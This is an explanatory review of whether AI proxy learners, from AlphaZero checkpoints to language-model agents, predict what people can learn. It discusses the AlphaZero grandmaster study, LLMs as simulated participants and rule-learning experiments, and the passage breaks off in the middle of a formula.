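# Whether AI Agents' Ability to Learn a Concept Predicts Human Learning

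## What does it mean for an AI agent to stand in for a human learner?

In a proxy study, researchers teach something to an AI system, called a proxy learner, and use the result to forecast how people would do with the same lesson. The proxy learner can be a small neural network, but it is often an agent, which is a language model that works through a task over several steps, often with memory and tools such as code. Researchers run proxy studies in place of experiments on people, or before them to decide which experiments are worth paying for. The accuracy of these forecasts is still an open question and depends a lot on what researchers are forecasting.

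Much of the demand for these stand-ins comes from interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside AI systems. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, each of which should respond to a single idea. One feature might respond to words like "integral" and "algebra", another to misspellings. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical list at 16,384 to 262,144 features and notes that researchers who check features by hand usually get through about a hundred. Language models handle the rest, writing and grading a description of each feature, so nobody finds out whether a person could learn anything from a given description.

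Even if a filter cuts the list to a few hundred promising concepts, that is still far too many to test on people. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested concepts from the chess program AlphaZero on grandmasters, and each grandmaster had time for only three or four. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes human evaluation as expensive and hard to replicate. It suggests that language models standing in for people could provide fast, cheap feedback while a method is being developed, though the end goal is still to teach real people.

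### Concepts, learners and explanations

A concept is a unit of knowledge that sorts cases or guides choices, and that a learner can apply to new cases. The phrase "unit of knowledge" comes from Schut and colleagues, who add that the knowledge must be useful for some task and free of irrelevant detail. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use it to pick out birds. *Machine Teaching* (2017) has a simpler definition, a mapping from any example to a label. That definition fits a concept like "this text is a recipe", where every answer is right or wrong, better than it fits a chess plan, though one can always treat the recommended move as the label.

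Kim, Hewitt and colleagues define a machine concept as a property whose value depends on some function of the machine, such as "the model would refuse this request" or "neuron 1383 fires". People may not have a word for such a concept.

The learner is the person or AI agent being taught, and an explanation is any material meant to teach the concept, such as a description, a rule or a set of chosen examples. An AI agent can learn from an explanation in two ways. In in-context learning, the explanation is placed in the model's input, and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built simulated copies of survey respondents this way, putting each person's answers to over 500 questions into the input. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. A 2026 essay in Nautilus describes Centaur, a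 language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human responses from 160 psychology studies. What a model learns in context is lost once the input is cleared, and the two methods can give different results for the same lesson, so a report that an agent learned a concept is incomplete unless it includes the method used.

### Learnability, and what people confuse with it

Learnability is how much a given learner improves on unseen cases of a concept after a fixed amount of teaching or experience. For a concept $c$, a learner $\ell$, teaching material $m$ and a budget $b$ of time or examples,

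$$L(c;\ \ell, m, b) = A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}},$$

where $A$ is the learner's accuracy on cases that the teaching material did not include. Someone who sorts 50% of new texts correctly before a lesson and 80% after it has gained 30 points. Change the learner, the material or the budget and the number can change too. No concept is learnable in the abstract.

*Teaching with IMPACT* (Trimbach and Littman, 2019) starts from the PAC setting, a standard mathematical model in which a learner gets randomly drawn examples and must, with high probability, end up approximately right. Some classes of concepts are unlearnable in that setting, but the paper gives algorithms that provably learn the same classes efficiently when a knowledgeable teacher chooses which data the learner sees in each round.

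Whether an AI agent can stand in for a person depends partly on how the agent learns. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) reports that when teacher and student neural networks are trained jointly, the teacher learns to give examples that work well for the student but that people typically cannot make sense of. Training the two in turn can produce examples that people can use. The number of examples matters too, because an agent that reads a thousand is not learning under the same conditions as a person who gives up after twenty.

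Researchers easily mistake other properties for learnability, such as simulatability, the ability to predict a model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a typical simulatability score. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples that activate it, then predicts which texts in a held-out set also activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Testing on new cases is the right idea, but the model is tested only once, at the end, so there is no baseline. The same model also writes the description and makes the predictions, so the score doesn't show whether another learner could learn from the description. The same prediction task does measure learnability if a new learner is tested before and after reading the description.

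An AI agent can also be asked to judge whether a concept is easy to learn. Asking takes less work than teaching, but the agent's opinion can be wrong, and Schut and colleagues thought it difficult to say beforehand which chess concepts were more teachable without introducing human bias. Language models' judgements are suspect for a further reason. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses "potemkin understanding", where a model does well on one test of a concept but badly on another that a person who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but fail to spot metaphors in a text. If a model can define a concept correctly without understanding it, the model's judgement that a concept is easy is very weak evidence that it is.

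An agent that scores 95% both before and after a lesson has gained nothing, perhaps because it already knew the concept, while people might gain 40 points from the same lesson. Looking only at the final score would count the agent's prior knowledge as learning. This is a serious problem for language models, which are trained on so much text before any experiment starts. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model playing a novice in education research stays too competent or drifts back towards expertise, especially if the researchers only prompt it to act ignorant. A teachability filter partly addresses this by keeping a concept only if an AI student lacks it at first and improves after being taught it.

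### Four claims a proxy study might make

Someone who reports that agents "predict" human learning could mean any of the following:

1. Equal scores: agents and people make the same gains on the same concepts.
2. Same order: agents and people rank the concepts alike, whatever their absolute scores. The degree to which they do so is their rank agreement.
3. Screening: agents weed out the concepts that are hopeless for people.
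4. Choice of explanation: if one explanation of a concept helps agents more than another does, it helps people more too.

Requiring agents and humans to score equally is by far the most demanding standard. If agents met it for every concept and every explanation, they would meet the other standards too. But most researchers don't need that much. A researcher with 300 candidate explanations and room for five in a human trial needs to know which five to test.

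In an invented example, agents and people learn five rules for sorting short texts. Everyone starts at 50% accuracy, which is guessing, and gains are in percentage points on new texts.

| A text belongs if it… | Agents' gain | People's gain | Agents' order | People's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names a colour | 48 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| is in the past tense | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2 |
| gives a reason for something | 41 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
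| has more nouns than verbs | 34 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| has a third word longer than its fifth | 27 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The two orders are identical, but the scores differ by 10 to 26 points in every row. A researcher who could test only two rules on people would pick colour and past tense, and would be right. But if the same researcher assumed that people would gain as much as the agents, they would expect a gain of 27 points on the word-length rule and find a gain of one.

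Screening is difficult with these same numbers. A reasonable-looking cutoff, such as dropping any rule on which agents gain less than 10 points, would drop no rules, even though people learn almost nothing about word length. A cutoff of 30 would work, but only someone who had already seen people's results would know to choose it. Screening could also work where ranking fails, if agents failed on exactly the concepts that people can't learn but their gains on the other concepts followed a different order from people's.

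None of this shows whether agents can help choose between explanations, because each rule came with only one. Testing that requires at least two explanations of the same concept. Agents could judge explanations decently even if they order concepts badly.

### Language models in place of research participants

Teaching agents in place of people is a small part of the much larger practice of using language models to simulate people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) gives a short history. Argyle and colleagues gave language models the backstories of different social groups and compared the models' answers with those of real subgroups. Aher and colleagues reproduced classic experimental effects but also found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which the models were more accurate than people. Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with a thousand people.

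AI agents are attractive stand-ins for human participants mostly because they cost less. The essay in Nautilus cites a study in which researchers spent $2,125 on AI surrogates for exploratory work that would have cost an estimated $375,000 with human participants. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, believe that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. The savings have limits, though. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that one survey in a recent test had 8,512 human respondents, but the researchers used a subsample of 6,700 because of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6.

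Hullman and colleagues classify the ways researchers substitute models for people by when human data is used. In "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that models match people in one setting, then use them in place of people in related settings. In "simulate-then-validate", researchers use models only to choose what to test on people next, which is a sensible way to use a proxy learner. Statistical calibration combines a human sample with a larger set of model predictions and corrects for differences between the two.

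An AI agent can replace a human learner outright only if the test material was not in the model's training data and the model's errors do not vary with whatever the researcher is studying. Errors that average out to zero can still bias a comparison. If agents do better than people on rules that a few lines of code can check and worse on all others, their average may match the human average exactly, but any comparison between the two sorts of rule will be wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which model-made labels were 90% accurate, yet more than half of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them missed the true value. They also point out that a researcher who could be sure the errors were harmless would no longer need the simulation.

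The most favorable result for AI stand-ins comes from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Stanford University (2025) reports that its simulated answers to 476 experimental treatments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, about as accurate as human experts' forecasts. The study came out in *Nature* in July 2026. taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch* reports that GPT-4 overestimated the effects roughly twofold (human forecasters also overestimate) and did much worse on 15 large studies with field experiments. As in the invented table, the order was roughly right but the scores were wrong. Steve Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia, accepts that the model could often tell more effective interventions from less effective ones, but sees no reliable way to skip human research.

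Screening looks worse because models can let through most of the effects that a screen is meant to filter out. In a set of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues review, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects originally reported. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

Other recent tests gave discouraging results, even for averages. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) found that AI respondents missed the human results by an average of 12 percentage points over three surveys, and by 16 for Republicans and people who lean Republican. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people and their digital twins. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model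 without personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

Most of this evidence concerns opinions, which have no correct answer, so a poor score on a political survey is weak evidence of whether an agent and a person would find the same rule hard. Errors that make agents more competent than people are more worrying. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways in which digital twins distort human behaviour, and it resembles the hyper-accuracy that Aher's group found. This is one distortion among several in a survey, but in a study of learning it inflates the score the researcher wants to measure. It would undermine the claim that agents and people score equally, though the order of difficulty of the concepts might well still be the same for both.

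Two systems can also match in behaviour but differ in mechanism. The essay in Nautilus gives the example of a digital clock and an analogue one, where each perfectly predicts the other's reading but not the ticking. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in mechanism in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They gave models a researcher's earlier work and asked them to reason as that person would about a later, different topic. Another language model graded how well the reasoning fitted the researcher. For Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3, the earlier work made little difference to the grades, while work on the same topic as the test clearly improved them. That looks more like copying material on the same topic than picking up a way of thinking.

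The Nautilus essay, whose author once ran slow and laborious eye-tracking studies of language, also raises the concern that the ease of simulation may steer scientists towards questions that models can already answer. If researchers use agents to screen concepts, they will discard any that people could learn but agents cannot, and they will never discover the mistake because they won't test those concepts on people.

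## How was an AI student used to choose chess concepts for grandmasters?

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted candidate chess concepts from AlphaZero, discarded nearly all of them with the help of an AI student, and taught 13 of the rest to four grandmasters. All four improved. The study doesn't show that an AI student can predict what people will learn, mainly because nobody taught the discarded concepts to a grandmaster.

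The student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, a neural network that only plays chess. It served as a proxy learner, but a very different one from a language-model agent.

### Extracting candidates from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who is winning (the value). Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

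Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed on the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. Any knowledge that only the stronger version has must have come late in training, so it is more likely to be complex.

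When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, given by a vector $v$ with one weight per number. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the vector, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line from the same search:

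$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ for those after $t$ moves of the worse line, and $T$ for the length of the lines. The chosen line must score at least as high on the concept as the worse line at every step. Of all the vectors that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This pushes most of the weights to zero, making the vector sparse, and the researchers used it to try to keep irrelevant detail out of a concept. A vector of all zeros satisfies the formula as printed, so a working version must also require the chosen line to score higher by some margin. For plans that are good because they avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

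A huge number of vectors satisfy the inequalities from one pair of lines, so the researchers also used worse lines that branch off later in the chosen line, each of which adds more inequalities. They ignored pairs where both lines looked about equally good, since AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary.

The researchers searched two late layers, 19 and 23, because these seemed to represent more concepts in AlphaZero's games than in human games. They compared the number of independent directions that the activations span in each set of games. Layer 19 had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, and layer 23 had 6,771 and 6,544, respectively. These counts are a loose indication at best, since a direction need not correspond to a concept.

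After finding a vector for a concept, the researchers looked for prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher on that vector than a worse line at every step. The prototypes are the only teaching material in this study, because the method produces no written description of a concept. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

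### The teachability filter

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas, or patterns that applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues used a teachability filter, which required a student that didn't yet know the concept.

A total beginner would be no use, because a small set of positions can't teach anyone chess from scratch. The researchers turned to checkpoints, saved copies of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which already play chess but don't know everything the final version knows. They measured how much a checkpoint knew about a concept with

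$$\text{overlap}(\pi_s, \pi_t) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\big],$$

where $\pi_s(x)$ and $\pi_t(x)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each move in position $x$. The expression in the sum is one if their most probable moves are the same and zero if not, so the overlap is just the share of test positions on which student and teacher prefer the same move. The student was the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. Taking the latest one gives the strongest available player that still mostly disagrees with the teacher on these positions.

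Teaching meant fine-tuning the student to reduce

$$\text{loss}(\pi_s) = \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Because the loss depends on the probability the teacher assigns to every move, the student received much more information than the right answer to each puzzle. Afterwards the researchers measured the overlap again on prototypes that the student had not trained on. The rise in overlap measures how learnable the concept is for this student with this kind of lesson.

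Almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved far less on the concept than with prototypes. In the published examples, the student was a checkpoint from 16,000 iterations into training. Fifty passes over a small set of prototypes raised its performance on the concept to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

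However, training on prototypes also worked better than training on random positions when the test positions were random. So at least part of the benefit was probably general chess skill, perhaps because the prototypes were more instructive positions overall.

### What the 97.6% refers to

Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts were filtered out when they chose the student, which was the latest checkpoint whose overlap with the teacher was below 0.2. This figure doesn't measure how many concepts the student failed to learn, because a concept can be removed at this step if the available student already agrees with the teacher too often, regardless of whether the concept can be taught.

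It is odd that a rule for picking a student would remove so many concepts, because a sufficiently early checkpoint would disagree with the teacher about almost anything. The discarded concepts may include some that a suitable student tried and failed to learn. But the paper doesn't count these separately, so the evidence doesn't show that the discarded concepts are unteachable, even to AlphaZero's own checkpoints.

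The concepts that remained went through a second filter, for novelty. For this, the researchers worked out a set of basis directions from the activations for grandmasters' games, $u_i^{h}$, and another from those for AlphaZero's games, $u_i^{a}$. A concept's novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2.$$

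The first term is the error left after rebuilding the concept vector as closely as possible from $k$ directions in the human games, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games capture the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the student test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the student test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this one.

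A concept can score high on novelty even if someone has already thought of it, because the human games were a sample and the activations came from AlphaZero's network. The researchers acknowledge that a concept found this way may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions, in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. In phase 1, each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. In phase 3, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to phase 1 or phase 3, and the players saw no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

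| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6 points, which is what 7 out of 16 would produce.)

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, call it statistically significant, and conclude that people could learn most of the concepts. The standard error, which measures how much an average might vary by chance, looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, must have a standard error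 of at least 0.3. That would put the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. The improvement could well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. Each phase also had only four puzzles per concept, so one lucky guess can change a concept's result from "unchanged" to "improved".

The players' comments show what the concepts were like. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works with Black's pawn on h6 but would otherwise lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster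 described the idea as "not natural". This player's score on the concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. To narrow it down, they mapped how the concept relates to ones people have already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Because the concept has no name, the only sign that a player has learned it is that they find AlphaZero's moves more often.

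### What the improvement leaves open

Players improved on 62% of the concepts that passed the filters. It is unclear whether the AI student contributed to that result, because nobody knows how often the same players would have improved on the rejected concepts. If that rate were also 62%, the student's results carried no information about human learning, whereas a rate of 10% would mean the filter was excellent. Comparing the student's gains with the players' gains across the 13 concepts would not settle the question, since a correlation can shrink or vanish in a group already selected for doing well on one of the two measures. The obvious remedy is to include some rejected concepts among those taught to players.

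The researchers used the AI student mainly to check that a concept was informative, meaning that another system could use it to play better. They didn't set out to test whether the student's learning predicted human learning. World champions also have little time, and it would have been hard to ask them to spend hours on concepts that had already failed a test.

The study also had no untaught group, so players might have done better in phase 3 simply because they had warmed up or got used to the style of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues suggest that seeing AlphaZero's solutions might also have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They respond that top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas and so are arguably harder to prime than weaker players, but they accept that the size of the effect is unclear.

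This reply is only partly convincing. A world champion knows that strange moves exist, but may not know that the strange move is usually right in these puzzles. The AI student also had a version of the lesson that used random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for grandmasters, with some of them shown AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, would have distinguished learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero.

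Each player also saw different concepts, because the researchers wanted to cover as many as possible. The data therefore can't show whether the first player's gain of 42 points and the fourth's of 9 reflect the players, the concepts or the puzzles they happened to get. The researchers list uneven puzzle difficulty and overthinking as further influences on the scores. They call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

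Even a larger study of grandmasters would leave open whether an AI student is a good stand-in for a human one. Self-play turned an early checkpoint into the final AlphaZero, so there was little doubt that such a network could learn what AlphaZero knows. The filter tested whether it could do so quickly, from a few examples. People bring different habits to the same examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board than human players do. A concept that depends on ignoring the value of a queen might therefore be easy for a checkpoint but hard for a grandmaster.

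Champions also don't represent people in general. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues for inventing new words for machine concepts, notes that the study targeted champions because they were more likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's strategies. Schut and colleagues think other players may need to be taught in a different way than with puzzles and solutions.

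Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. The researchers published every prototype they used with the grandmasters, so anyone could teach the accepted concepts to other players or to language-model agents. But AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so it is difficult for anyone else to recover and teach the rejected concepts.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Later chess research has used parts of the method without repeating the human test. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) applied sparse concept vectors to a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six concepts that people already have names for, such as control of the centre. They could detect these with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18. AlphaZero's concepts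 came from late layers too. If human concepts are also harder to detect there, the filter may have been choosing among ideas that people would find especially hard to connect with what they know, and testing those ideas on an AlphaZero student would not reveal this.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their vectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, which makes memorised openings useless. Vectors fitted to ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960, depending on the concept. The test for AlphaZero's student required less generalisation, because the prototypes were randomly split between training and testing.

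*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) used language models and no AI student. The models write each chess idea, or motif, as a short program that returns true or false for a position. The researchers then test whether the motif picks out good positions that were not used to build it. Some of the bad positions in the test closely resemble good ones, which exposes superficial motifs such as "Black has a pawn on d6". When the researchers simply asked the language model Fable 5 for motifs, the average score was 3.1%. It rose to 29.6% when the model proposed motifs over 100 rounds and kept those more common in winning positions than in losing ones.

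Fifteen titled players then compared pairs of explanations. Over 232 responses, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.8% to 71.5%, which barely includes the 50% expected if they had no preference. Two players who judged the same question made the same choice only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation 77.5% of the time, but those questions account for only 71 responses. Press and Golubev measured preference, and a player can like an explanation without playing any better for it. They cite work by Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) that comes closer to comparing human and AI learners by testing whether people and language models can use written chess plans when the opponent's replies change.

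Kim and colleagues have proposed another way to do without a separate AI student. They imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that would question a player, identify ideas just beyond the player's current ability, and design puzzles to match. This tutor would choose concepts by observing the player directly, so it would not need to use a checkpoint's results as a substitute for the player's.

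## Do language models and people find the same rules hard to learn?

Language models and people broadly find the same rules hard to learn, at least when the rules are about the shape, colour and size of objects. Both do better on rules about a single object than on rules that compare it with others. But models fail on some rules that people learn easily, and the most thorough comparison doesn't report how closely the rules' order of difficulty for models matches their order for people. It improves on the AlphaZero study because people attempted the hard concepts as well as the easy ones.

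### What makes a rule hard for people

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared how easily people learn six types of category. Each type splits eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differ in three features with two values each, such as color (black or white), shape (triangle or square) and size (large or small).

In type I, a single feature determines which objects belong, so all the black ones might belong. Type II combines two features, so black triangles and white squares might belong, but not white triangles or black squares. Types III to V are rules with exceptions. In type VI, no single feature or pair of features helps, so people more or less have to memorise the objects. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces human results in which the average error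 rate was 2% for type I and 20% for type VI, with the other types in between.

In 2000 Jacob Feldman, another psychologist, connected difficulty with logic. The longer the shortest logical formula for a category, the harder people find it to learn. One way to measure length is to count how often the formula mentions a feature. Let $b$ stand for black, $t$ for triangle and $l$ for large. Type I needs one mention, $b$. Type II needs four:

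$$(b \wedge t) \vee (\neg b \wedge \neg t),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Type VI needs ten:

$$\big(b \wedge ((t \wedge l) \vee (\neg t \wedge \neg l))\big) \vee \big(\neg b \wedge ((t \wedge \neg l) \vee (\neg t \wedge l))\big).$$

The length of a formula depends on which operations it may use, as Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) explain in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. With only "and", "or" and "not", the rule "red or square, but not both" takes a much longer formula than "red or square". If "exactly one of" were also a basic operation, the two formulas would be equally long. So even if an AI agent preferred simple rules as strongly as people do, it could rank the rules differently, because different rules are simple for it.

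### The "wudsy" task

Piantadosi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,596 people online. Each participant had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language that applies to some objects and not others. They saw a set of one to five coloured shapes, marked the ones they thought were wudsy, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen as they moved on to the next set. They had to wait five seconds for each mistake. A full run had 25 sets, or about 75 objects.

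Suppose that "wudsy" means "the only blue object in its set". The first three sets might look like this:

| Set | Objects | Wudsy | What a learner could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium blue circle, large green triangle, small yellow square | the blue circle | It could mean blue, circle or medium. |
| 2 | large blue triangle, small green circle | the blue triangle | Circle and medium are wrong, and blue still fits. |
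| 3 | small blue square, large blue circle, medium green circle | none | Blue is wrong too, so the other objects in the set may matter. |

A rule like "blue or circle" is propositional, meaning a learner can apply it by looking at one object at a time. "The only blue object in its set" is a first-order rule because whether an object fits it depends on the other objects in the set.

People labelled 78% of the objects correctly, compared with 56% for guessing. They learned "circle and blue" more easily than "circle or blue", and "blue or green" more easily than "circle or blue", which mixes colour with shape. Longer rules were generally harder, as Feldman would predict, but people quickly learned some first-order rules, such as "one of the smallest".

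For each rule, Piantadosi and colleagues made two lists of examples, and about 20 people completed each list. Average scores on the two lists correlated at 0.9 across rules, so the order of difficulty depended mostly on the rules rather than on which examples people saw. This makes the data unusually good for testing an AI stand-in for human learners.

### Ten language models on the same rules

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave the task to ten language models. They replaced each picture with words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and kept the correct labels for earlier sets in the model's input so that the model could learn from them (in-context learning). They used one list per rule, with data from about 22 people per list on average. They count 112 rules, 34 propositional and 78 first-order, while Piantadosi and colleagues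 count 108.

This task has an advantage over school or exam questions because its odd lists of shapes are unlikely to resemble anything in a model's training data.

The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, by which point a learner has seen most of the examples.

| Learner | Propositional rules (%) | First-order rules (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 | 14.0 |
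| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 | 18.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3 | 75.4 | 19.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.6 | 74.0 | 17.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 89.2 | 75.8 | 13.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 82.9 | 66.6 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 81.2 | 75.4 | 5.8 |

The other two models were versions of GPT-2, which could take in only 14 sets. The larger version scored 72.2% on propositional rules and 66.7% on first-order rules, and the smaller one scored about 70% on both. By the same point, people had reached 90.0% on propositional rules and 75.3% on first-order rules.

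Nine of the ten models found first-order rules harder on average, as people did. This shows agreement only on which of two large groups of rules is harder. A researcher choosing among concepts would also want to know whether models and people agree on which rules are harder within each group.

GPT-4's scores on the propositional rules are a poor guide to which ones people find harder, because they are too high to differ much between rules. Its accuracy was 98.7% on 34 rules with about 18 objects each, or roughly eight mistakes in total. It must therefore have scored 100% on most of the rules, though people found some of them much harder than others.

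Loo and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. GPT-4 scored in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules and Gemma 7B on 12.5%, compared with about 18% for a randomly chosen participant. Both models look like fairly ordinary participants by this measure, but a model can match a typical person overall and still do poorly on different rules than people do.

The conditions weren't quite equal either. People and chat models such as GPT-4 got the correct labels only after finishing a set. Gemma 7B labelled one object at a time and got the correct labels for earlier objects in the same set, which could help a lot with rules that compare those objects. This may partly explain why Gemma beat GPT-4 on first-order rules.

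### Predicting people's answers object by object

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistakes as people, so Loo and colleagues also compared individual answers. For each object, they took the share of people who called it wudsy and the probability the model gave to the label "True". They calculated $R^2$, the square of the correlation between these two numbers, across all objects and rules. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that a linear function of the model's probabilities predicts the shares of people exactly.

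The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 7B on a separate list of examples for each rule. They trained one copy to match the proportion of people who gave each answer and the other to give the correct answers. On lists that neither copy had seen, the copy trained on human answers explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 57.6% for the copy trained on correct answers. However, the copy trained on correct answers was more accurate, with 92.7% accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

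The 84.8% figure is easy to overinterpret on its own, because people are right most of the time and any model that is also right most of the time will agree with them on many objects. Even the copy trained on correct answers, with no training on human answers, explained more than half of the variation. The 27-point difference between the two copies is better evidence that the first had learned something about the mistakes people make.

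When a run of examples led people into mistakes, the copy of Gemma trained on human answers often made mistakes at the same points. Loo and colleagues also tested a Bayesian model, a program that searches through logical formulas and weighs each one by how simple it is and how well it fits the examples. This model learned more rules than the copy of Gemma, including some that people generally failed to learn, but its answers were less like people's, which made it a worse proxy for human learners.

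Without fine-tuning, language models predict people's answers much less well. Loo and colleagues got an $R^2$ of 0.484 for GPT-4 in March 2025 and say the original Gemma 7B did about as well. They cite an earlier figure of about 0.42 for GPT-4 from Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell. Most proxy studies would use a model without fine-tuning, because their purpose is to avoid collecting human data.

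Ellis (2023) had already found in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* that human data can make a big difference. Part of the paper used the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. After seeing only the number 16, people rate 64 as about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that the concept includes the other powers of two.

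Ellis had a language model propose up to 100 concepts in plain English, such as "powers of two", and then weighed each proposal $C$ by

$$p(C \mid X_1, \dots, X_K) \propto p(C) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(X_k \mid C).$$

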